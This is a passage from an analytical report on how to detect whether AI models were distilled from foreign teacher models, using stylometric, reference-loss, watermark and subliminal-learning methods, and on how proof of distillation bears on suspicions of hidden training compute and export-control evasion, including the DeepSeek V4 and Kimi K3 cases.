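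His comparison has an advantage over the Copyleaks test because it uses two versions of the same model. Anything the versions share, such as V3's pretraining text, can't explain why they differ. The dates also fit, since Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro two months earlier. The American agencies later listed Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models DeepSeek allegedly distilled.

But a model's style can change without a new teacher. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on standard collections of mathematics problems, and found that the more the weights changed, the easier it was to tell the models from their originals. This doesn't explain why R1 would have moved towards Gemini in particular. But Paech didn't publish an error rate, and a tree of this kind always places a model next to something. To judge his suggestion, an analyst would need to know how often models move to a different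 branch between versions when their developers haven't changed teachers.

### Tracing a known teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model's writing reveals which of several teachers it had. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five open models. The tasks included summarising articles, answering questions and following general instructions. They knew the true teacher in every case, so they could count wrong identifications.

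Measuring how closely the student's text resembled each teacher's was barely better than chance at identifying the right teacher. The researchers had also expected the student's own teacher to assign its text a higher probability than the other teachers did, but this wasn't reliable either.

Grammar was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition. A simple classifier trained on these sequences identified the right teacher for about 50 to 70 per cent of texts, depending on the task, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Wadhwa and colleagues say it is unclear how useful this accuracy would be in practice. They also assumed that the true teacher was among the five candidates, which an analyst studying Kimi or Qwen can't do.

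### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A more accurate method measures how much better the suspected model predicts a teacher's text than an earlier version of the same model does. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* gives each candidate teacher the score

score = (earlier version's loss on the teacher's text) − (suspected model's loss on the same text)

A model's loss on a text, here averaged over the text's tokens, is lower when the model predicts the text better. Suppose that between two versions of a model, the loss on Claude's text falls from 0.90 to 0.70, while the loss on GPT's text falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The scores are the drops in loss, 0.20 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT. Claude's lead of 0.10 is called the margin.

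The comparison with the earlier version is needed because some teachers write text that any model can easily predict. The researchers fine-tuned small students on the outputs of three teachers and kept the 19 students that improved. Using the loss alone, they never identified two of the three teachers, but with the comparison they picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. They also picked R1 from ten candidates for seven publicly released models known to have been trained on R1's outputs.

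Deciding whether a model had any of the candidate teachers is harder than choosing the most likely one. The researchers set a minimum margin using students with known teachers and required that the same teacher be identified with two separate sets of prompts. This rule detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of an ordinary Llama model.

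To measure false positives, they removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test identified another candidate as the teacher. It did not do so for any of the 19 students. But when they set the minimum margin without using any of the true teacher's students, the test identified a wrong teacher for five of the 19. An analyst who has no known students of Claude to work with should therefore expect a higher error rate than in the best results.

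The method also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers gave it only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. This requirement is a serious obstacle for outsiders because the providers of Claude and o1 hide much of the reasoning. Anthropic wouldn't have this problem because it can read Claude's full reasoning and download Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic could run the test and let an independent laboratory repeat it.

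The researchers also tried the method on models whose teachers are unknown. R1 was the strongest candidate teacher for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released two months after R1. For R1 itself, o1 and an early version of QwQ ranked near the top. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the result for R1 is especially weak. They compared R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, so the score reflects nearly everything DeepSeek changed between the two. R1 might predict o1's text better simply because R1 had also learned to reason.

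A positive result wouldn't show how much the student gained from the teacher. In one experiment, the method identified the correct teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. A test this sensitive can identify a teacher that contributed almost nothing to the student's capability.

### Marks that a provider plants in advance

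A provider can make its text easier to trace by planting a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but anyone with the secret key can detect. In a common scheme, the key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each point in the text. The provider's software makes green tokens slightly more likely, so marked text contains more of them than the roughly 50 per cent found in ordinary text.

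A student that trains on marked text can inherit a weaker form of the pattern. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, test for it by giving the student many short contexts and measuring how often its next token is green. Their null hypothesis is that the student's output has no connection with the key. If so, the chance of a result at least as high as the one observed is at most

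p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

where n is the number of contexts, g is the observed share of green tokens and γ is the expected share, here 0.5. With 10,000 contexts, a green share of 52 per cent gives a p-value of about 0.0003, which is strong evidence of the mark. A share of 51 per cent gives 0.14, which is not. To get p below 0.001 at 51 per cent, the provider would need about 35,000 contexts.

A watermark test protects against false accusations better than a style classifier does. The watermark key is random, so a model that was never trained on the watermarked text should not favour its green tokens, however closely the model's writing resembles the teacher's. The provider therefore doesn't need undistilled models for comparison.

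The drawback is that watermarks make the teacher's text worse. The ordinary scheme promotes every green token by the same amount, including ones that make no sense in context. Antidistillation fingerprinting tries to promote only tokens that a student is likely to learn from. The provider runs a small stand-in for the student alongside the teacher, and adjusts the score of each token t by an amount proportional to

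qₜ × (1 − L) if t is green, and −qₜ × L if it isn't

where qₜ is the probability that the stand-in gives to t, and L is its total probability for all green tokens. If L is 0.6, a green token with a probability of 0.3 gets +0.12, but one with a probability of 0.001 gets only +0.0004. Unlikely words therefore stay unlikely.

Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on text marked in this way and 100 on unmarked text from the same teacher. In their most realistic setting, the provider could see only the student's output, didn't have its training data, and had used a stand-in from a different model family. The test flagged 55 of the 100 marked students and none of the unmarked ones. The ordinary watermark caught 24. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the results, so a provider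 that set one in advance might do worse.

Strengthening the mark made the teacher considerably less accurate. At the strength used for this test, it answered 67 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with about 80 per cent with a weaker mark and 52 per cent with a stronger one. Few providers would accept that loss for paying customers, so Xu and colleagues expect them to mark only the replies to accounts they suspect of extraction. The signal then weakens if the student's developer mixes marked text with text from other sources.

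Marking only the replies sent to suspicious accounts also makes a student model much less likely to pick up the mark from web pages. If a provider marked all of its replies, customers would post some of them online, and a foreign developer could pick up the pattern there. A provider could use a different key for each group of accounts, which would connect a finished model to particular access records.

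Detection methods are also becoming less demanding. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a detector that needs only text written by the suspected model. It compares the result for the real key with results for decoy keys that the provider never used, which show what a chance match looks like. Further training on clean data can weaken this signal. No watermark detector helps if the provider didn't plant a mark before the developer collected the text, as Huang, Tong and Chen point out in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). It is too late to add a mark to the exchanges of 2024 and 2025.

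### Subliminal learning

A teacher's traits can sometimes pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

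The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely related ones. This limits its use as a fingerprint, even though a developer can't delete a trait that no reader can find in the data. The researchers give a mathematical reason for the limit. If two models start with the same weights and one of them changes slightly, training the other on any of its outputs pushes the other's weights in a similar direction. This argument doesn't apply to a model that starts with different weights.

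Subliminal learning is unlikely to reveal whether Kimi or DeepSeek learned from Claude, because a Chinese laboratory that pretrains its own model doesn't start from Claude's weights. It might be useful where a developer downloaded an open-weight model and trained it on the outputs of another model built on the same base. An inherited trait would then also be evidence that the two models shared a starting point.

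### Other reasons why models write alike

The most common alternative explanation for a match is that the model was pretrained on web text written by chatbots. As with false names, comparing the base model with the fine-tuned version helps show whether the match came from pretraining.

Two developers may also have bought similar data. Companies that sell example answers can supply several laboratories, and their writers follow instructions about tone, length and layout that could give each customer's model the same habits. Some writers may secretly use a chatbot, so a developer could train on its outputs without knowing it. Outsiders can't see these contracts, so they would find it hard to rule out this explanation by testing the model.

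Like a false name, a style can reach a model indirectly, through an intermediate teacher that learned from OpenAI's outputs. This would still matter for estimating compute, because the student benefited from a teacher. But OpenAI's access records would be the wrong place to look for evidence.

Similar training can also produce similar writing without any shared text. Many developers reward clear structure, a polite tone and careful checking of steps, and human raters in different countries may prefer the same qualities. Huang and colleagues add that easy tasks produce false matches because most good models give much the same answer. They correct for this by comparing the suspect model with reference models.

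### Designing a fair test

A sound test needs positive controls, so the analyst first fine-tunes several models on the alleged teacher's outputs and checks that the test detects them. For comparison, other models should learn the same tasks without that teacher. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, made such a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher. They trained some small Llama models on its reasoning traces and others only on reference answers, then used the two groups to turn a suspected model's score into a p-value. At a 2 per cent false-positive level, the test detected every distilled model. The study was preliminary and covered one teacher and one kind of student.

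Controls of this sort are expensive at full scale. If an analyst simply ranks the suspect against models that had no such teacher, the suspect must outscore at least 49 of them to reach the 2 per cent level. An analyst can afford to train 49 models with 3 billion parameters, but not 49 the size of Kimi K3. The analyst will have to use smaller controls and accept some doubt about whether the error rate is the same for a frontier model.

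Models released before the teacher are easier to use as negative controls. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, came out seven months before Claude Fable 5, so it can't have learned from Fable. If a test finds Fable's fingerprint in both K2 Thinking and K3, it is probably detecting something that Fable shares with older Claude models, or with chatbots in general. Older models were trained on less chatbot text than new ones, though, so they may produce fewer false matches. Models that came out shortly before the teacher are therefore better controls.

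A small number of negative controls cannot establish that a test has a low false-positive rate. If none of 20 controls triggers the test, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 controls with no false positives.

The list of candidate teachers should include the alleged teacher's rivals, its older versions and any open-weight models that might have been intermediaries. A longer list raises the chance of a false match, so the analyst has to correct for the number of comparisons. With ten independent candidates and a 5 per cent threshold for each, the chance of at least one false match is 40 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5 per cent for each candidate. If the analyst tests 20 suspected models against all ten candidates, there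 are 200 comparisons and the threshold falls to 0.025 per cent.

A large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant, so a small p-value isn't enough to show distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* tested models for o1's tendency to use unusual typographical characters. Three of Google's Gemma models showed a statistically significant trace of this tendency, although the researchers didn't expect them to have learned from o1. Student models trained on o1's outputs scored 0.057 to 0.073 on this measure, while the highest-scoring Gemma model scored 0.037. The threshold for detecting distillation should therefore be based on the scores of control models rather than set at zero.

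The choice of prompts also affects accuracy. In Modarres and colleagues' experiments, a classifier choosing among eight models was right for 95 per cent of replies that gave advice or argued a case, but for only 36 per cent of replies that rewrote a supplied passage. Open-ended prompts leave more room for a model's own style. The analyst should test each language separately, since a classifier trained on English was right for only 39 per cent of Chinese replies. The analyst should also fix the prompts, the candidate models and the threshold before looking at the suspected model's results. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adjusting the test until the result matches the expected teacher.

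Finally, the analyst should report how many positive controls the test missed. Rewriting the teacher's text or mixing in other data before training weakens the signal, so some of the positive controls should be models trained on altered or diluted text. If the test catches only one in seven known students of a teacher, as happened with the Llama model, failing to find that teacher's fingerprint is almost no evidence that a developer didn't use it.

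## Deciding between distillation and hidden compute

Proof that a developer distilled a foreign model makes hidden compute less likely but doesn't rule it out. Distillation may explain the whole capability gap that looked like evidence of hidden compute, or it may explain only part of the gap and hide the contribution of hidden compute. To tell these cases apart, an analyst compares the size of the gap with what distillation could plausibly contribute, then looks for things the foreign model's outputs can't supply, such as knowledge that model lacked or enough chips to serve many customers.

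### Why proof of distillation doesn't clear a state

Suppose that, before testing a state's model, an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the state used hidden compute and a 50 per cent chance that its developers distilled a foreign model. Assume for now that neither makes the other more likely. The analyst also estimates how often each combination would produce a large capability gap. Better algorithms or inflated test scores can produce a gap even without either. All figures are illustrative.

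| What the state did | Probability beforehand | Chance of a large gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 5% | 2.25% |
| Distillation alone | 45% | 40% | 18% |
| Hidden compute alone | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Both | 5% | 80% | 4% |

The products add up to 27.25 per cent, the overall chance of a large gap. Hidden compute accounts for 7 percentage points of that, so once the analyst has seen the gap, the probability of hidden compute is 7 ÷ 27.25, or 26 per cent.

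If investigators then prove distillation, only the rows that include it still apply, and the probability falls to 4 ÷ (18 + 4), or 18 per cent. If they rule distillation out, the probability rises to 3 ÷ (2.25 + 3), or 57 per cent.

The 18 per cent is lower than 26 but still nearly twice the 10 per cent the analyst started with, because even when distillation is certain, a large gap is twice as likely if the state also had hidden compute (80 per cent against 40). Proof of distillation would bring the probability back to 10 per cent only if a large gap were equally likely with or without hidden compute. In this example, an agency that closed every case once distillation was proved would miss hidden compute in almost one case in five.

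Proof of distillation changes little because the gap alone already made distillation 81 per cent likely. Ruling distillation out would be more informative, but investigators can rarely do it. Tests for a teacher's name or style miss many distilled models, so an analyst who finds no trace of a teacher shouldn't adopt the 57 per cent estimate.

The answer depends heavily on how easily distillation alone could have produced the gap. If the gap is so large that distillation alone would produce it only 10 per cent of the time, instead of 40, and everything else stays the same, hidden compute is 51 per cent likely once the analyst has seen the gap. Proof of distillation then lowers that only to 47 per cent. For a gap that large, the important question is how much distillation contributed, since whether it took place hardly matters.

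### What remains of a sevenfold gap

Suppose a model has a capability gap of 7 and distillation supplied a factor of 3. Because the factors multiply, the analyst divides:

7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3

Subtracting would give 4, which overstates the remainder. If the known compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a remainder of 2.3 means the model performs as if its developer had used 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a teacher. Hidden compute could explain the extra 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but so could better algorithms. If better algorithms were worth a further factor of 1.5, the remainder would fall to about 1.6. A developer with no secret data centre could also produce a remainder of this size by leaving its reinforcement learning out of its declaration.

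The factor of 3 is uncertain. If it is between 1.5 and 5, the range suggested earlier for a broad index, the remainder is between 1.4 and 4.7. The gap is also uncertain. If the gap and the distillation factor could each be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the remainder is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. Its range is then 0.9 to 6.2, which includes 1, the value at which no hidden compute is needed to explain the gap.

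A gap of 20 with the same errors would leave between 2.5 and 18 unexplained. Distillation would then not be enough to explain the gap, even if the analyst had proof that it happened. The remaining candidates would be hidden compute, better algorithms and misleading scores.

### Obscure facts and base models

Further evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. In the example, the odds of hidden compute are 2 to 9 once distillation is proven. An observation four times as likely with hidden compute as without it would raise the probability of hidden compute from 18 to 47 per cent. High scores in competition mathematics are nearly useless as evidence, because a model trained on a teacher's reasoning traces can achieve them with little compute.

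Recall of obscure facts is a more promising way to tell the two apart. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, from text that mentions them, and even a large set of reasoning traces covers relatively few. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the weak factual recall of OpenAI's mini models and the best OpenThoughts student. A model that knows far more obscure facts than you would expect from its size and declared training text may therefore have had more pretraining than its developer admits.

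To test this, an analyst could switch off web search, ask the model about minor officials, local bus routes and forgotten journal articles, and compare the results with those of open-weight models whose training is better documented. The most useful questions are ones the alleged teacher gets wrong, since the student is unlikely to have learned the right answers from it. But the number of facts a model can store probably depends on its total parameters, whereas its training compute depends on the active ones. Kimi K3 uses less than 4 per cent of its parameters at a time, so it might recall many facts relative to its training compute even if none of its training was hidden.

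If the developer has published the base model, the analyst can test it too. Most distillation from closed models happens after pretraining, so the base model is better evidence of the developer's own compute than the fine-tuned version is. The analyst measures how well the base model predicts text written after its training ended, then compares the result with those of base models whose compute is known. If the base model is ordinary for its declared compute and only the fine-tuned version is exceptional, hidden pretraining is unlikely. An exceptional base model points to hidden pretraining or better algorithms.

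This test can go wrong in both directions. A teacher can improve the base model too, since developers may add synthetic text to pretraining. And if the hidden compute went into reinforcement learning, the base model would look ordinary. For K3 there is no measurement, but *On Kimi K3* gives an informed impression that Moonshot is closer to the American frontier in post-training than in pretraining, as one would expect of a developer with a good teacher and limited compute.

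### New and private benchmarks

Developers can't easily tune a model to a test they haven't seen, and they are less likely to have collected a teacher model's answers to similar questions. If hidden pretraining made a model generally better, it should do well on both new and familiar tests. A sharp drop on new tests suggests that the developer tuned the model to known benchmarks or distilled a narrow set of skills.

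The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found such a drop in DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old (CAISI, 2026). On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on six of those benchmarks.

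| Benchmark | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | CAISI's selection of challenges from a university platform | 32 | 46 |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 44 | 60 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 |

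V4 Pro matches or beats Opus in mathematics and science but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests. The cyber figure is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks. Opus scores about 200 points higher on CAISI's overall scale, which corresponds to three times the odds of solving a given task.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also oversees export controls, so it isn't a neutral party. But it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. It also ran the weights on rented chips, so DeepSeek couldn't forward the questions to Claude the way Anthropic says it forwarded some customers' requests.

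The choice of tests can remove most of a capability gap. The six months between a two-month and an eight-month lag equal about seven ECI points at the frontier's recent pace. On the OpenAI line used earlier to convert scores into compute, seven points correspond to a factor of about 7. The conversion is crude, but it means that an analyst who relied on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks could find a sevenfold gap in compute where CAISI's benchmarks would show none.

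CAISI's earlier evaluations also suggest caution about Chinese models' headline scores. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber operations and mathematical reasoning.

Private tests are better for ruling out hidden compute than for proving it. If a model does poorly on new tasks, there is less unexpected capability to explain. A good result shows that the ability is real, but the developer could have obtained it from hidden compute, broad distillation or its own declared reinforcement learning.

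### Skills the teacher didn't supply

A student model can't learn a skill directly from a teacher model that lacks it, or from one whose provider blocks the relevant answers. The most detailed published example comes from British and American tests of Kimi K3, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was an exploit-writing benchmark with 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

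The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced offensive requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. The two institutes tested the American models with these safeguards switched off, which revealed skills that a distiller could hardly have captured from filtered answers.

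That explanation fits the results, but K3 would also have done badly if Moonshot had never trained it for cyber operations. K3 also showed some ability, completing the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's experiments further weaken the explanation, because distilled models gained dangerous abilities from exchanges that contained little about those abilities. A stronger test would compare several blocked subjects with unblocked ones of similar difficulty, and run the same comparison on models that had no foreign teacher. If K3 fell behind only on subjects where Claude refuses to answer, distillation would be much harder to dispute.

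The opposite result would be more useful in a search for hidden compute. If a model is much better than every available teacher at a skill that is hard to train, its developer must have added something of its own, such as human examples or a lot of reinforcement learning. The analyst can then estimate how much compute that training would take and check whether the developer declared enough.

A capability is equally hard to attribute to an alleged teacher that appeared after it. R1's skill in competition mathematics, for example, predates every reasoning model on the American agencies' list of DeepSeek's teachers.

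Analysts can apply the same idea to a series of models by checking whether progress speeds up when a new teacher becomes available. *On Kimi K3* notes that K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Moonshot therefore doesn't seem to have made a sudden leap in 2026 that would need a new teacher or a new secret cluster to explain it. But the trend may reflect years of distillation and undeclared chips, so a model that stays on it could still have relied on either.

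### How much service a developer can offer

A teacher's outputs can help a developer train a model, but running that model for customers still takes about two operations per active parameter for each token generated. An analyst who can estimate how many tokens the service generates can therefore calculate a lower bound on the developer's supply of chips.

Suppose a company generates a trillion tokens a day with a model that has K3's 104 billion active parameters:

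2 × (104 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day

If each H800 ran at a tenth of its top speed, this service would need about 24,000 chips, 12 times the cluster that DeepSeek declared for V3. In seven weeks it would use about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the rough estimate for training K3. A company that offered this much service but declared only 2,000 chips would need to explain where the rest of its compute came from.

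Service volume is good evidence of how many chips are in use but much weaker evidence of how much compute went into training. A company may have acquired the chips after it trained the model, rented them abroad or used Chinese chips that are better suited to running models than to training them. When the weights are open, other companies may provide much of the service. If Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude, some of their apparent service also ran on someone else's chips.

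Poor service doesn't prove that a lab is honest about its compute either. *On Kimi K3* describes access to K3 as spotty in its first days. Moonshot may have been short of chips, or it may have been using its chips to train its next model.

### The White House memorandum and GLM 5.1

If distilled models were good only on familiar benchmarks, a strong result on a private test would be evidence against distillation and for another explanation, such as hidden compute. The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 supports that reasoning by claiming that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable "on select benchmarks" (quoted in Lebovic 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*).

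Noah Lebovic's counterexample is GLM 5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. He tested both models on ten unpublished security flaws that he and his colleagues had found earlier, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. A model passed only if it found and exploited the flaw. GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6, as did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was also allegedly distilled from Opus. Qwen 3.5 had done well on public benchmarks but badly on these flaws, so Lebovic thinks the memorandum's claim was true until a few months earlier.

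His result is hard to attribute to memorised test questions, but it doesn't overturn the memorandum's general claim. Ten problems in one field are a small sample, and Lebovic warns that they don't represent the models' full range. He also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1. Safety training may have limited Opus 4.6 on some attacks, whereas the institutes that tested K3 took steps to reduce refusals. When those institutes tested a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, it scored only 24 per cent on the exploit benchmark, compared with 76 per cent for the leading American models.

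The counterexample also works only if Z.ai distilled Opus 4.6. Opus was about two months old when Lebovic published his results, which left little time for collection and training. Anthropic's February accusation didn't name Z.ai, and the 3.4 million exchanges it later attributed to the company date from June and July, after GLM 5.1 came out. If Z.ai had no help from Opus, the result shows that a Chinese laboratory can build a good security model, but it isn't evidence about distilled models.

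Even so, the memorandum's rule is too simple for an analyst to rely on. Earlier experiments showed that a student can surpass its teacher, so a strong private result doesn't rule out distillation. But if the student is far better than its teacher, the analyst should ask how much of its own compute the developer used to improve the student beyond the teacher's level.

### DeepSeek V4 and the Blackwells in Inner Mongolia

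DeepSeek V4 is a useful test case because American officials alleged both undeclared chips and distillation. On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American rules bar from export to China. Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, which carries the Reuters report, says the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official also thought the model had probably relied on distillation from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic published its first accusation against DeepSeek the same day.

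The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy criticised American export controls without addressing the allegation, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry wasn't aware of the circumstances. Reuters expected the model within days, but DeepSeek didn't release V4 until April.

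In November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, provided technical evidence. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that the published weights of both V4 models match Blackwell chips, while V3's weights match the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800s DeepSeek declared.

The method relies on traces of a model's initial weights. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking values generated from a starting number called a seed. Where each value goes depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes most of the weights, but a few keep almost their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced these surviving values. Those in V4-Flash, the smaller model, matched a chip with 148 cores, and those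 in V4-Pro matched a chip with 152.

Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a hardware test in which a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, 445 of them exactly, while a Hopper chip could not reproduce them.

DePue's error checks are much better than those behind most style tests. With so many combinations, he expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from random variation, but the weakest match he reports is 20 sigma. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it. Outside confirmation is still limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with the laboratories in question. Soha cites an analysis that found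 that the public code lacked the data for V4-Pro and that no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests.

If the findings hold up, they support the official's claim about the type of chip, but they don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. They also concern only the machine on which DeepSeek created the initial weights. DeepSeek could then have trained the model on other chips, although it seems odd to use scarce Blackwells only for that first step.

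Undeclared chips also don't necessarily mean hidden compute, because the rule that multiplies active parameters by training tokens gives the same number of operations on any chip. DeepSeek could have used banned Blackwells and still reported V4's size and training text honestly, in which case the chips would explain none of its capability gap. DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, but he derives this from the model's reported size and amount of training text. If DeepSeek understated the text, his estimate would be too low, so it can't reveal undeclared operations.

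Access to such chips makes hidden compute more plausible. Suppose it raises the analyst's initial probability from 10 to 30 per cent. If V4 had a large gap and investigators had proved distillation, the probability of hidden compute would be 46 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the original example.

V4 may not have a large gap, however, since CAISI found it eight months behind the frontier. The published evidence of distillation is also thin for this model. Anthropic attributes only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek before V4's release, and the 12.1 million from July came too late to contribute. DeepSeek may have used other teachers or collected outputs that Anthropic missed. There is good public evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells, and some distillation is plausible, but there is little evidence of a large contribution from a teacher or of undeclared operations.

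American officials made the same pair of allegations about Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. DePue's method later matched K3 to the GB200 or GB300, which supports Kratsios's claim about the type of chip. As with V4, the method can't show whether Moonshot used more operations than outsiders have estimated. Moonshot's use of Blackwell chips also doesn't show how much of K3's capability came from Claude.

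### Does distillation vindicate export controls?

Anthropic uses distillation to defend export controls. It says people misread fast Chinese progress as a sign that innovation has overcome the controls. It also argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so limiting chips limits distillation too.

A capable Chinese model doesn't by itself show that its developer invented a way to manage with fewer chips, or that the developer had hidden compute. If distillation from a teacher model accounted for a factor of 3 in a sevenfold gap, an observer who credited Chinese algorithms with the whole gap would greatly overestimate them. The observer might also overlook hidden compute. If DePue is right, several leading developers also had restricted chips. Their progress would then be poor evidence of innovation, and it would suggest that the controls leak.

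The strongest reply is that export controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and a rival that catches up by querying a chatbot defeats that purpose. Anthropic partly concedes this when it says that distillation undermines the controls. On this view, American companies should protect their models better, and restricting more chips would not address the problem. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor similarly arguing that nobody can stop software at the border and that the solution is to strengthen one's own defences.

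Supporters of the controls can answer that a policy may work without working perfectly. The relevant comparison is with how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could buy as many chips as they liked. Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, told Reuters that Chinese AI companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short they were of domestically made AI chips. DePue's estimates, which put each of the Chinese training runs he examined at roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells, are compatible with that. Controls that let through a few thousand chips may still keep out hundreds of thousands. But none of this measures how much the controls have lengthened the American lead, and the size of the lead alone can't settle the question.

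Anthropic's claim that extraction requires advanced chips is weaker. Sending requests takes ordinary servers, and the provider's chips generate the answers. An article from The Economist, republished by Mint, gives this as the main attraction for Chinese laboratories, which can use other people's machines to produce training data and save their own chips for training. Fine-tuning on the answers doesn't take many chips either. For a model of K3's size, one pass through 400 billion tokens would take

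6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The 2,048 Hopper chips that DeepSeek declared for V3 could do this in about five days at 30 per cent of their top speed. DePue's results also count against the idea that the biggest distillers need the newest chips. Anthropic attributes by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, yet the newest Alibaba models that DePue could examine match Hopper chips rather than Blackwells. But Hoppers are still powerful, and Alibaba may have used Blackwells for models whose weights it hasn't published.

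A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. A developer needs a strong base model to turn a teacher's answers into a frontier model, and it gains more if it follows the fine-tuning with long reinforcement learning. Both take a lot of compute. Chip restrictions therefore limit how much a laboratory can do with the answers, even if they hardly limit how many it can collect.

This disagreement affects how an analyst should treat proof of distillation. The original example assumed that distillation and hidden compute were independent. If distillers need more chips, a state that distils is more likely to have hidden compute. Suppose the initial probability of hidden compute is 15 per cent for states that distil and 5 per cent for those that don't, which keeps the average at 10 per cent. The probability is then 28 per cent once the analyst has seen the gap and 26 per cent after proof of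 distillation, so the proof barely lowers it.

If developers instead distil because they lack chips, the figures could be the other way round, with 5 per cent for states that distil and 15 per cent for those that don't. Proof of distillation would then lower the probability from 24 to 10 per cent. Distillation is a poor defence for a state accused of hiding compute if Anthropic's argument is correct, and a better one if distillation replaces scarce chips. The public evidence doesn't settle which argument is closer to the truth, since the laboratories accused of distillation include some whose models match Blackwells and some whose models match only Hoppers.

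## What declarations and inspections could establish

Under an agreement that limits training compute, each state should declare how many operations its own developers used and, separately, which teacher models they learned from. An honest state needs the list of teachers to explain why its models are more capable than its compute would suggest. If states didn't also declare the number of operations, a dishonest one could attribute the whole gap to distillation. Inspectors can check much of what a state declares about its own training, but checking where a teacher's outputs came from is harder and usually requires help from the teacher's provider.

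### Whose operations count

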